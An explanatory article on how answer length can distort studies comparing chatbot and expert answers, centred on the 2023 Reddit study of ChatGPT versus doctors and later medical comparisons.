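# Answer length in studies that compare AI answers with expert answers

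## How answer length can distort a comparison between AI and experts

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have run many studies comparing a chatbot's answers with those of doctors, therapists, advice columnists and other experts. Raters in blinded comparisons, who don't know who or what wrote each answer, have often preferred the chatbot's. The chatbot's answers have also often been longer, sometimes several times longer, so part of the preference may come from length rather than better advice. That part varies in size from study to study, and every method for measuring it has problems.

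### The standard study

For *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) picked fifty questions at random from ten well-known advice columns, such as *Dear Abby* and *Miss Manners*. They put each question to the language model GPT-4 in a new chat session, kept its first answer, and deleted anything that revealed who wrote either GPT-4's answer or the columnist's. Around 400 online participants each read one question with both answers and chose which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better. They learned only afterwards that a computer had written one of the answers. When asked which one, 54% guessed correctly, about the rate expected by chance.

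Researchers usually summarize such choices with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one side's answer. A win rate of 50% means no overall preference, and any excess over 50% is that side's advantage above chance.

Some studies collect ratings instead of choices. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians rated advice from GPT-4 and from experts in a Swedish newspaper column for scientific quality and empathy. The clinicians couldn't tell which was which, but they rated answers higher when they believed an expert had written them, which is a good reason to hide who wrote each answer. The choice of raters also matters. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a comparison on sleep questions in which laypeople found ChatGPT more helpful than sleep specialists, while professionals found the specialists more helpful.

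Blinding does nothing about length, though. Any rater can see at a glance that one answer is twice as long as the other.

### Why the AI usually writes more

Most of the experts in these studies wrote their answers for some purpose other than the comparison. A doctor on a forum answers strangers unpaid and in spare minutes, and a columnist has a fixed amount of space. Howe and colleagues point out that doctors' answers in two earlier medical studies, one of which used questions from Reddit, averaged only 52 and 50 words, with some as short as 17 or 20. Forum replies tend to be short anyway. In the Reddit threads that *RECOM* (2026) used as its reference set, the average direct reply was 19 words long.

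Chatbots can easily add another paragraph to an answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews evidence that models often use more words than necessary, even when explicitly told to be concise. Instructions do affect length to some degree. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), changing the prompt from "concise" to "detailed" raised the median answer length of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 505.5 to 1,904.5 characters, and its score also rose. Researchers can therefore largely set the length of the AI's answer, but they often leave it at the default.

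### What length could do by itself

Suppose raters pick the longer answer 65% of the time, whoever wrote it, and the AI's answer is longer in 90% of pairs. Suppose also that the two sides' answers are otherwise equally appealing. The AI then wins 65% of the pairs in which it wrote more, and 35% of the rest:

0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62

That is a 62% win rate, even though the answers are otherwise equally appealing. In a study with a few hundred raters, it would probably be statistically significant and easy to turn into a headline.

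The same arithmetic limits how much of a win rate length can explain. If the AI's answer were longer in every pair, these raters' preference for longer answers would give it a win rate of only 65%. For length alone to produce an 80% win rate when the AI's answer is longer in 90% of pairs, raters would have to pick the longer answer 87.5% of the time.

The 65% figure looks about right for how often judges choose the longer answer, but it is probably too high for the effect of length alone. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large comparison of human and AI judges on multilingual answers, AI judges picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when the gap was 40 to 100 words, and humans did so slightly more often. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work that a model had written to different standards of quality. They chose the better piece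 66.9% of the time, and the better piece was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Both results combine a preference for length with a preference for whatever the longer answers did better.

### Confounder or mediator?

Papers in this field usually call length a confounder. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, for example, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) want to measure content quality "without being confounded by response length". Strictly speaking, "confounder" is the wrong word. According to *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, confounding occurs when the supposed cause and the outcome have a common cause. If researchers took the chatbot's answers from easy questions and the doctors' answers from hard ones, difficulty would be a confounder, because it would influence both who answered and how good the answer looked.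 The standard design rules this out by giving both sides the same questions.

Whether an AI or an expert writes an answer affects its length, not the reverse, and the length then influences the vote. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls a variable on the path from cause to outcome a mediator. People in other fields also confuse mediators with confounders. According to *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect*, investigators usually adjust for any variable that correlates with both exposure and outcome, and mediators meet that criterion as easily as confounders do.

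Adjusting for a confounder gives a better answer to the original question, whereas adjusting for a mediator changes the question. One question is which answer people prefer when each author writes as much as they normally would. This preference reflects the total effect of authorship, and *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* advises against adjusting for the mediator when estimating it. A clinic that wants to know how patients will react to a chatbot's replies needs this estimate. The other question is which answer people would prefer if both were the same length, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. Anyone who claims that AI expresses more empathy than doctors do, and doesn't just write more, needs an estimate of this second effect.

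The result of a comparison at equal length can also depend on which length is chosen. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that a controlled direct effect can change with the level at which the mediator (here, answer length) is fixed. A doctor's answers might be better than a chatbot's when both write 50 words, because she knows what matters most, and worse when both write 200.

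Holding length equal can also remove something raters have good reason to like, because extra words often carry extra information. Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the judge. Detailed answers beat default ones, and default ones beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, so length alone didn't explain GPT-4's choices in those tests. Other AI judges do seem to favour padding. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five models preferred an expanded answer to its shorter original in a test designed so that a quality-sensitive judge would not, while a fourth, Claude, leaned slightly towards the original. Favouring a longer answer for reasons other than what the extra words contribute is called "length bias". None of these tests used human raters.

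### Four ways of handling length

The easiest option is subsetting, which means repeating the analysis only on the cases in which the human answer was long. This requires no new answers or raters. However, it estimates the AI's win rate against experts who happened to write long answers, and they may be quite different from experts in general.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary civics class that is supposed to raise voter turnout. A researcher compares only the students who have little interest in politics after the class. Because the class has already interested everyone it could, the uninterested students left in the class group are the hardest to persuade, and the class can appear to lower turnout. Selecting long expert answers can cause a similar problem. A doctor who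 writes 200 words when 50 is normal may be unusually careful or may be answering an unusually messy question, while 200 words is ordinary for a chatbot. The resulting bias can be of any size and in any direction. The mistake is easy to make: Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals had conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. A "long" human answer can also still be much shorter than the AI's.

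A stricter version keeps only the pairs whose answers are close in length. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used it to compare two variants of a question-answering system, with AI judges. On computer science questions, one variant won 57.4% of all pairs, 50.0% of pairs whose answers differed by at most 200 characters, and 44.8% of pairs that differed by at most 50. On materials science questions, the same variant's win rates were 58.9%, 56.1% and 54.8%. Its lead seems to come from length in computer science, but mostly from something else in materials science. However, a tighter limit leaves fewer pairs to analyze, and at 200 characters the confidence intervals for both subjects included 50%.

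Length adjustment keeps all the pairs. The analyst fits a statistical model, usually a regression, of how preference changes with length, and uses it to predict the win rate at equal length. This works if nothing unmeasured influences both length and appeal, but in these studies something nearly always does, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. An expert who cares about a question will write more and also write better, so the estimated effect of length may include the effect of care. Adjustment is also less reliable when AI and expert answers barely overlap in length. If every AI answer is longer than every expert answer, the win rate at equal length is pure extrapolation. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for AI story generation, compared systems only over the range of lengths they shared. That range held 80% of all observations, but only 38% of those from one group of outputs.

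The third approach, length matching, fixes the lengths before anyone rates the answers. Howe and colleagues did this in a second survey by telling GPT-4 to answer "in less than X words", where X was the length of the columnist's reply. GPT-4's answers averaged 143.2 words and the columnists' averaged 142.2, although individual pairs rarely matched exactly. Word counts need to be checked because models follow such limits unevenly. Under an identical limit of 50 words, the five models in *RECOM* had averages ranging from about 12 to 33 words. Matching estimates the preference at one length, normally the expert's, and gives little evidence of what people would prefer if the columnist had room for 280 words.

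Length inversion goes further and makes the shorter answer the longer one. Yang and colleagues kept the better piece of legal work and had the model write the weaker one again, with a target that turned the gap around. If the better piece had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new target was 1,300. The same lawyers then judged the new pair. To interpret the change, the researchers split the advantage above chance into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q:

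before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is half of the drop. In the invented example above, swapping which side is longer in every pair would take the AI from 62% to 38%, so L is 12 points, Q is zero, and length accounts for the AI's whole advantage. If the AI had instead gone from 70% to 46%, L would still be 12 points, but the other 8 points of its advantage would come from something other than length. This calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewrite changed only length. Yang and colleagues warn that the second assumption may fail, since a longer draft can contain more useful analysis.

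Matching answers on length has the same weakness, because shortening an answer can change more than its length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how serious this can be, using reward models (programs that score text as a stand-in for human preference). They asked a language model to flip the sentiment of a text without changing anything else, then to flip it back. The scores did not return to their original values, because the model had also fixed typos and changed other features. They therefore compared the first rewrite with the second, so that both texts had the same side effects.

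### What essay graders do

Since long before chatbots, researchers have argued about whether graders who favor longer school essays are biased or are using a fair rule of thumb, given that a developed argument takes some space. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, cite a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between an essay's length and its score. In one analysis of the essay section of the SAT, the American college admission test, word count explained 39% of the variation in scores. Experience doesn't seem to weaken the link, as two studies found it slightly stronger among experienced raters than among novices.

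Fleckenstein and colleagues tried both adjustment and an experiment. For the adjustment, they used 2,389 essays, scored by trained raters, that German and Swiss students had written in 30 minutes for an English test. The students' measured English proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. This does not prove that the raters were biased toward longer essays, because the proficiency measure left out skills such as vocabulary and building an argument, and students who are better at these may well write more.

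The experiment gave 84 trainee teachers short, medium and long essays at each of three score levels, so that length and quality were unrelated. The trainees rated short essays higher than long ones, with averages of 3.11 and 2.70 on a scale from 0 to 5. The penalty for length fell mainly on weak essays. This result is hard to interpret because quality was defined by the trained raters' scores. If those raters reward length, then a short essay with the same score as a long one is the better essay, and the trainees may have noticed this.

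Together, the two results rule out a fixed bonus per word that all graders give. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the rater and the task. In a timed essay, length can be a sign of fluency, while in an email it can look like rambling. The rule of thumb that longer answers are better makes sense for students because writing another hundred words in half an hour takes some ability, but a chatbot can produce them on any subject, whether or not they add anything.

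## Doctors and ChatGPT answering medical questions on Reddit

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) made comparisons of AI and expert answers famous. Clinicians compared doctors' answers on the discussion site Reddit with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of their ratings. Headlines reported that a chatbot had beaten doctors at both advice and empathy. But ChatGPT's answers were four times as long on average, and the study did not control for length.

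### How the study worked

Ayers and colleagues took their questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where people post medical questions and volunteers answer them. They couldn't use real patient messages because ChatGPT didn't comply with US medical privacy law, and removing identifying details might have changed the questions. The forum's moderators check the credentials of anyone who claims to be a health professional. The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with a reply from a verified doctor. In late December, they pasted each question into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the answer.

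Five clinicians rated the answers, three to a question, for 585 ratings in all. They read the patient's question and then both answers in random order, with giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. Each clinician picked the better answer, then scored both for quality and empathy on scales from 1 to 5. All five were co-authors of the paper. They didn't know who had written which answer and hadn't seen any early results, but the paper notes that their role could have biased them.

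| | Doctors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Middle half of lengths | 17–62 words | 168–245 words |
| Average quality score | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy score | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

ChatGPT's lead was larger on empathy (1.5 points) than on quality (0.9 points). The doctors' answers averaged 52 words, but a quarter had 17 words or fewer and three quarters had no more than about 62, so a minority of long replies pulled the average up.

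### ChatGPT's win rate against longer answers

Ayers and colleagues knew that length might be a problem, and they repeated the analysis on the longer doctors' answers only:

| Doctors' answers included | ChatGPT's win rate (95% confidence interval) | Advantage above chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% (75.0–81.8) | 28.6 points |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% (66.3–76.9) | 21.4 points |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% (54.0–69.3) | 12.0 points |

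ChatGPT's advantage shrinks by more than half from the top row to the bottom row. These groups overlap, since the longer half of the doctors' answers includes the longest quarter. Subtracting the overlap implies that ChatGPT won about 86% of ratings against the shorter half, about 81% against the next quarter, and 62% against the longest quarter, so most of the drop comes from the longest quarter.

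Restricting the comparison to the longest quarter of doctors' answers doesn't show that length explains a bit over half of ChatGPT's advantage and that the other 12 points are real, because the lengths were still far from equal. That quarter starts at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168. The published figures imply that the longest quarter averaged at most about 174 words, and it could have averaged that much only if most of the other doctors wrote almost nothing. If the other three quarters averaged 10, 25 and 47 words, which fits the published figures, the longest quarter averaged about 126.

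With those guessed averages, ChatGPT's win rate falls by about one percentage point for every four words the doctors add, between 47 and 126 words. Extending the line to 211 words would put ChatGPT at roughly 42%, so it would lose. That estimate is unreliable because the averages are guesses and the two-hundredth word may matter much less than the fiftieth. If later words do matter much less, ChatGPT could stay well above 50% at equal length. The published data are compatible with either outcome.

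The questions in the longest quarter may also differ from the rest. One of them is probably a question from a 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for an aortic coarctation, a narrowing of the body's main artery. The patient had read that people who don't get treatment as infants live to 35 on average, and was panicking. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) prints both answers. The doctor wrote about 300 words and ChatGPT about 260, though ChatGPT's answers were usually longer. The doctor explained that the figure of 35 applied to people who never get treated, named the tests that would settle the diagnosis, and said that the patient probably had none of the usual complications so far. ChatGPT defined the condition and said that the outlook depends on many factors, but did not mention the figure of 35.

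If doctors tend to write long replies when they have something specific to contribute, ChatGPT would do worse on those questions even if length had no effect on the raters. But looking only at a subset of questions could bias the result in either direction.

The longest quarter of physician answers is also small, with about 49 questions and 147 ratings. The published confidence interval is about as wide as it would be if those ratings were independent. But three clinicians who read the same two answers will often agree, so the true uncertainty is greater. If they had always agreed, the interval would run from about 48% to 76%. They sometimes disagreed, so the right interval lies between that one and the published one. Ayers and colleagues write that ChatGPT scored higher "even when compared with the longest physician-authored responses". This is true of the longest quarter as a group, but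 that group includes answers of little more than 60 words.

### What the extra words contained

The paper includes six pairs of answers. One pair is for a patient who asked about the risk of going blind after splashing bleach into an eye, which was now dry and irritated. The doctor answered in about 30 words and ChatGPT in about 215.

| | Doctor | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | None | Sorry to hear about the splash |
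| Risk of blindness | Patient will be fine | Blindness is unlikely |
| Instructions | Flush the eye | Rinse with water or saline for at least 15 minutes, holding the eye open; use artificial tears or ointment if it is only dry and irritated |
| Warning signs | None | Significant pain, redness, changes in vision |
| Where to get help | Poison Control, with its phone number | "Medical attention", with no number |
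| Hedges | "Sounds like" | "Unlikely", "may be able to" |

All three clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer. On average, they gave it 4.00 for quality and 4.67 for empathy, compared with 3.33 and 2.33 for the doctor's. They probably preferred it because it tells a worried patient how to rinse the eye, for how long, and which symptoms mean that rinsing is not enough.

ChatGPT's answer also contains plenty of padding. Four of its eight sentences are about rinsing, two consecutive sentences include "as soon as possible", and the last repeats the advice to seek medical attention. Everything useful, including the sympathy, fits into about 70 words, so about two thirds of the answer is padding. The useful part is still more than twice as long as the doctor's whole reply. If both answers had been limited to 30 words, ChatGPT would have had to drop useful instructions, and at 215 words each, the doctor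 would have had room to explain what "flush the eye" involves.

In other pairs, the doctor's short answer included information missing from ChatGPT's longer one. Replying in 17 words to a patient with pain, swelling and bleeding around the tailbone, a doctor suspected an infected pilonidal cyst and recommended primary or urgent care. ChatGPT's answer of about 245 words listed hemorrhoids, anal fissures, infection, abscesses, cancer and inflammatory bowel disease, but didn't mention a pilonidal cyst. Two of the three clinicians still preferred ChatGPT's answer.

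Another patient asked how urgently to see someone about a hard lump on the penis. ChatGPT suggested a cyst, an abscess or an enlarged lymph node. The doctor wrote that the lump was not an emergency and that there were no glands in that area, which seems to rule out a lymph node. All three clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer and gave it a perfect 5.00 for quality.

The doctor won only one of the six, on a cough that had lasted three to four weeks. In about 45 words, the doctor suggested a decongestant, warned about its rebound effect, and raised the possibility of mild asthma and a trial of an inhaler. ChatGPT wrote more than five times as much. It recommended covering the mouth when coughing and drinking plenty of fluids, although the patient had said that water didn't help. Two of three clinicians chose the doctor's answer, even though ChatGPT's had higher average scores for both quality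 (4.00 against 3.67) and empathy (3.00 against 2.67).

Ruben and colleagues took 65 of the original 195 pairs at random, leaving out cases in which the doctor had asked for more information. Eleven research assistants who didn't know that AI was involved scored the answers on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). ChatGPT's answers scored higher for biomedical information (2.07 against 1.51), for validating the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19) and for showing that the author had listened (2.41 against 1.56). The gap in reassurance was smaller (1.75 against 1.46), and there was no gap in medical jargon. ChatGPT's longer answers therefore contained more medical information as well as more sympathy.

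The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed, with doctors averaging 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. A 17-word answer will seem hurried almost whatever its content, so this feature comes close to measuring length. Ruben and colleagues report no adjustment for length on any feature, and a longer answer has more room to show the others.

### Whether chatbots hedge more

The common guess that chatbots write long answers because they qualify everything treats hedges, disclaimers and advice to see a doctor as the same thing. A hedge limits the certainty of a claim, as in "it is possible that". A disclaimer is about the author, such as a statement that it is an AI and can't give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor is an instruction and need not express any doubt. The doctor who told a patient with a head injury to rush to the emergency room if certain symptoms appeared was not hedging.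 The review *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* makes a similar distinction among the ways doctors deal with uncertain diagnoses. It lists referrals and safety netting (telling patients what to watch for and when to come back) as forms of reassurance, separate from the wording doctors use to disclose their uncertainty.

In the six published pairs, all of ChatGPT's answers advise seeking care, at least under some conditions. Five of the six doctors' answers do too, if advice to contact Poison Control counts. ChatGPT tends to repeat this advice, as in its answers about the cough and the tailbone pain. In the larger sample, Ruben and colleagues' coders, who were told to consider how often and how strongly each feature appeared, gave ChatGPT 2.71 for encouraging follow-up and the doctors 1.61.

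Hedges are harder to judge from the examples. ChatGPT's answer about the lump says in consecutive sentences that one cause is possible, that another is also possible, and that an accurate diagnosis requires an examination. The doctor's answer has no such hedges. But the doctors who suggested a pilonidal cyst and mild asthma hedged both suggestions in very short answers. None of ChatGPT's six answers includes a disclaimer, but this is weak evidence about whether it usually adds them, because the researchers had removed statements that revealed the author.

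A later study, *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026), did count disclaimers. It used 100 questions from iCliniq, a website where patients pay to consult verified doctors. In May 2025 the researchers gave these questions, with no special instructions, to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

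| | Doctors | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 193.5 words | 476.5 words | 889.1 words |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 9.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Answers with a disclaimer | Not counted | 10% | 58% |

Burns and colleagues describe disclaimers as very infrequent, particularly in ChatGPT's answers. This is accurate for ChatGPT, but more than half of Gemini's answers had one. A disclaimer takes only a sentence or two, so it can't explain why Gemini wrote almost 700 words more than the doctors. The researchers attribute the length to detailed explanations and lists of possible causes, whereas the doctors' first replies often consisted of questions to the patient. Burns and colleagues didn't investigate whether the extra detail was correct or appropriate. The longer answers were harder to read than the doctors', which were themselves well above the sixth-grade level that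 the American Medical Association recommends for patient materials.

The study did not count hedges or advice to see a doctor, so it can't show whether chatbots hedge more than doctors do. The little evidence from elsewhere suggests the opposite. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which language models favoured helpful, decisive answers and made limited use of hedges. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians rewrote passages in AI-drafted medical notes, they added hedges more often than they removed them. But doctors may be more cautious in a medical record that other professionals will read than in an answer to a worried patient. None of this research counted hedges in doctors' and chatbots' answers to the same patients, so there is no good reason to blame the length gap on hedging.

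### Did length pass for empathy?

Ayers and colleagues admit that raters could have "erroneously associated" the length of ChatGPT's answers with empathy. In Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?*, the physician Robert Shmerling explains that a detailed answer can come across as patient or concerned. Mirella Lapata, a professor of natural language processing, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* that without a control for length, nobody can tell whether the raters were judging style or content.

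The published pairs of answers suggest that length was not all that mattered to the raters. ChatGPT's answer on tailbone pain was longer than its answer on bleach, but it offered no sympathy and scored 2.00 for empathy, while the bleach answer scored 4.67. Tone could matter even when the doctor's answer scored higher for quality. In the head injury pair, the clinicians gave the doctor's list of danger signs 4.67 for quality and ChatGPT's answer 4.33, but they gave ChatGPT 4.67 for empathy and the doctor 2.33, and all three preferred ChatGPT's answer.

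In Ruben and colleagues' study, 1,454 online participants also rated the answers, each reading only one and imagining that they were the patient. ChatGPT still scored higher for empathy, at 3.25 against 2.60, but this lead of 0.65 points was less than half the 1.5-point lead in the clinicians' ratings. One possible explanation is that a two-line reply looks curt beside a four-paragraph one but more acceptable on its own. However, the online participants were also a different group of raters using a slightly different scale, and the researchers had told them, not always truthfully, who wrote the answer. Seeing only one answer may therefore not be the reason for the smaller gap.

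Burns and colleagues classified every sentence in the iCliniq answers as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions, then ranked these categories by their share of each answer. Neutral sentences came first in all of the doctors' answers and in 99 of 100 from each chatbot. Compassion came second in 57 of the doctors' answers, 80 of ChatGPT's and 51 of Gemini's, and neither chatbot differed significantly from the doctors on this measure. But the chatbots wrote much more, so a similar share means more compassionate sentences in total. Their sentences were also warmer. A doctor might write "I understand your concern", while a chatbot would tell the patient that feeling lost and frustrated was completely understandable. The researchers didn't ask anyone which answers they preferred, so their results can't separate the effect of warmer sentences from the effect of having more of them.

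Jessica Kelley, a nurse practitioner and one of the five raters, had a simpler explanation for the votes. She says in the Qualcomm Institute's press release, *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, that ChatGPT often addressed more aspects of the patients' questions. The bleach answer fits her account. Covering more of a question is a legitimate reason to prefer a longer answer, but the additional material may be wrong, and the clinicians never scored accuracy separately. James Davenport, a professor of information technology who also commented for the Science Media Centre, thought the doctor had given the more accurate answer to a patient who had swallowed a toothpick. The doctor wrote that the toothpick had probably reached the intestines. ChatGPT wrote that a patient without symptoms could safely assume it had passed through the digestive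 system, and all three clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer.

### Could the raters tell who wrote what?

Davenport also doubts that the blinding worked, because "length and style surely made it obvious in practice". Shmerling agrees that it probably failed for at least some answers. The published word counts support them. In at least half of the pairs, the doctor wrote no more than about 62 words and ChatGPT wrote at least 168. A rater who always guessed that the longer answer came from ChatGPT would have been right most of the time.

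It's less clear that this helped ChatGPT. Ruben and colleagues told some participants the truth about who had written an answer and misled others. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers 3.65 for empathy when they thought a doctor had written them and 3.30 when they knew a chatbot had. The doctors' answers scored 2.58 with the correct label and 2.33 with the wrong one. Correct labels therefore narrowed ChatGPT's lead, but it was still 0.72 points ahead. If the clinicians reacted the same way, working out who wrote each answer would have reduced ChatGPT's lead. But they may have reacted differently, because they were co-authors of a paper on whether chatbots could answer patients well, and one of them, Aaron Goodman, called ChatGPT "a prescription I'd like to give to my inbox" in the press release.

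### Were the doctors trying?

Davenport also complains that the doctors in the six examples "made no attempt to be empathetic", knowing that their answers were public, while ChatGPT's makers designed it for private conversation. Anthony Cohn, a computer scientist who commented alongside him, adds that doctors are usually short of time. Ruben and colleagues, whose own results favored ChatGPT, also say that how volunteers answer anonymous strangers probably doesn't represent how doctors treat their own patients, and that the results don't show the doctors to be inadequate.

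According to the press release, members of the research team found the Reddit exchanges similar to what they saw in their clinical work. But the paper calls the use of a forum its main limitation, and notes that a doctor who knows a patient may write a different answer. The comparison with iCliniq also suggests that the setting matters a lot. Doctors on that site, where patients pay, averaged 193.5 words, almost four times the Reddit volunteers' 52 and not far short of ChatGPT's 211 in 2022. The two sites differ in more than payment, but the iCliniq average shows that doctors write much longer answers in some settings.

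Davenport concludes that it is "not clear that an equivalent length comparison would favour ChatGPT". (He gives the win rate against the longest quarter as 60.2%, but the paper has 62.0%.) This seems right, because the subsets provide little evidence about answers of equal length. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) suggest making the comparison fairer by telling the chatbot to respond like a Reddit user. That would probably make its answers much shorter, and it would test whether ChatGPT is better than doctors at writing forum replies. However, patients who ask ChatGPT directly don't get forum replies, so the result would be less informative about the answers they receive. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) did control for length when they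 compared doctors and chatbots on 200 cancer questions from an online forum.

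## Later medical studies in which AI won, tied or lost

Since the Reddit study, researchers have compared doctors and chatbots on hospital messages, paid consultations and questions from other doctors. AI won some, tied one and lost others, one of them almost unanimously. None of the seven main studies below matched answer lengths, and only two report the length of both the AI's and the doctors' answers. One of those two, a study of messages to American clinicians, also tested whether longer replies got better ratings.

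### Satisfaction with replies to patient messages

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, took 59 messages that patients had sent to clinicians through their electronic health records and had two versions of GPT-4 answer them, with and without tailored prompts. Six clinicians rated the results, and the researchers kept the best version, a Stanford model with a tailored prompt. Thirty members of the public then rated their satisfaction with its replies and with the clinicians' original ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers report hiding the source from the clinicians who rated the replies, but don't mention hiding it from the members of the public.

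| | Clinicians | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 254 characters | 1,471 characters |
| Standard deviation of length | 199 characters | 392 characters |
| Average satisfaction | 3.05 | 3.96 |
| Effect of length on satisfaction (β) | 0.23 (P = .002) | 0.10 (P = .16) |

At six characters per word, the clinicians' replies averaged roughly 40 words and the AI's 245, close to the 52 and 211 on Reddit. The β in the last row is a standardized coefficient, so a value of 0.23 means that satisfaction is 0.23 standard deviations higher when a reply is one standard deviation longer. Longer replies from clinicians got better ratings, but the link was weaker and not statistically significant for the AI's replies. Kim and colleagues suggest that extremely short replies may lower satisfaction.

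Length could still explain the AI's lead, even though it hardly mattered among the AI's own replies. The two sets of replies barely overlap in length. The AI's replies were on average 1,216 characters longer, which is about six standard deviations of the clinicians' reply length, so probably no clinician wrote a reply as long as the AI's average. Estimating who would win at equal length requires extending one of the two slopes far beyond the replies it came from, and the two slopes lead to opposite answers.

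The paper doesn't report how much individual satisfaction ratings varied, but its standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points at most. Suppose it was 1.2. Extending the clinicians' slope up to the AI's average length gives

3.05 + (0.23 × 6.1 × 1.2) = 4.7

so clinicians who wrote 1,471 characters would beat the AI's 3.96 easily. Extending the AI's slope down to the clinicians' average length, which is 3.1 of the AI's standard deviations away, gives

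3.96 − (0.10 × 3.1 × 1.2) = 3.6

so an AI that wrote 254 characters would still beat the clinicians' 3.05.

A score of 4.7 out of 5 is hard to believe, so the clinicians' slope presumably flattens as replies get longer. That could also explain why the AI's slope is weaker. If each doubling of length adds the same amount to satisfaction for both clinicians and the AI, another hundred characters matters far less in a long reply than in a short one. Near each group's average length, the slope is about 0.24 points per doubling for the clinicians and 0.31 for the AI. The AI's replies were about two and a half doublings longer, so length would account for 0.6 to 0.8 points of its 0.9-point lead. If the ratings varied by 1.0 point instead of 1.2, the range would be 0.5 to 0.7.

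This calculation is only an illustration, and the internal medicine result counts against it. Internal medicine clinicians wrote the shortest replies, averaging 146 characters, so an extra sentence should help most there, but length had almost no link with satisfaction (β = 0.006). Endocrinologists wrote the longest replies of the three specialties, at 362 characters, and got the lowest average rating, 2.90. However, the internal medicine estimate comes from only about 26 replies and could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The AI's overall coefficient of 0.10 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.24, so its true value could be as high as the clinicians' coefficient.

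Kim and colleagues could have avoided this extrapolation by asking the AI for replies of about 254 characters. Their data don't show whether length explains most of the AI's lead or rather little of it.

The comparison also favoured the AI because the researchers had picked its best version, while the clinicians' replies were simply the ones they had sent at the time. The raters also hadn't written the messages themselves. A patient who has just seen a doctor may need only one line in reply, but a stranger reading that line will probably find it curt.

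### Drug queries from other doctors

AI lost most heavily in a study at a drug information centre, a service that advises doctors on medication. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used 70 consecutive queries sent to the centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Nearly all came from doctors and were about specific patients. The centre's staff draft each answer, and a senior physician has to approve it. The researchers gave the same queries, in German, to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and did not limit the length of its answers. Three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience compared the answers.

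ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, and the centre's had a median of 77. The raters preferred the centre's answer in 207 of 210 comparisons. All three raters gave the centre's answers a median of 5 for quality of information, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave ChatGPT's a median of 2.

The main reason seems to be that ChatGPT was often wrong. Depending on the rater, 33% to 56% of its answers contained a factual error, compared with 6% to 17% of the centre's. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. The centre's worst errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that one of a patient's drugs could cause depression.

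Krichevsky and colleagues also gave raters a reason to mark down padding. Their definition of quality included completeness but also parsimony, which meant not dwelling on irrelevant or redundant information.

The blinding failed. When asked which answers came from AI, the three raters identified ChatGPT's in 209 of 210 cases. All three had also co-written the paper, so a prejudice against AI may have widened the gap, for instance by making them look harder for ChatGPT's mistakes. But ChatGPT's confusion of insulin with a painkiller was a serious mistake regardless of any prejudice.

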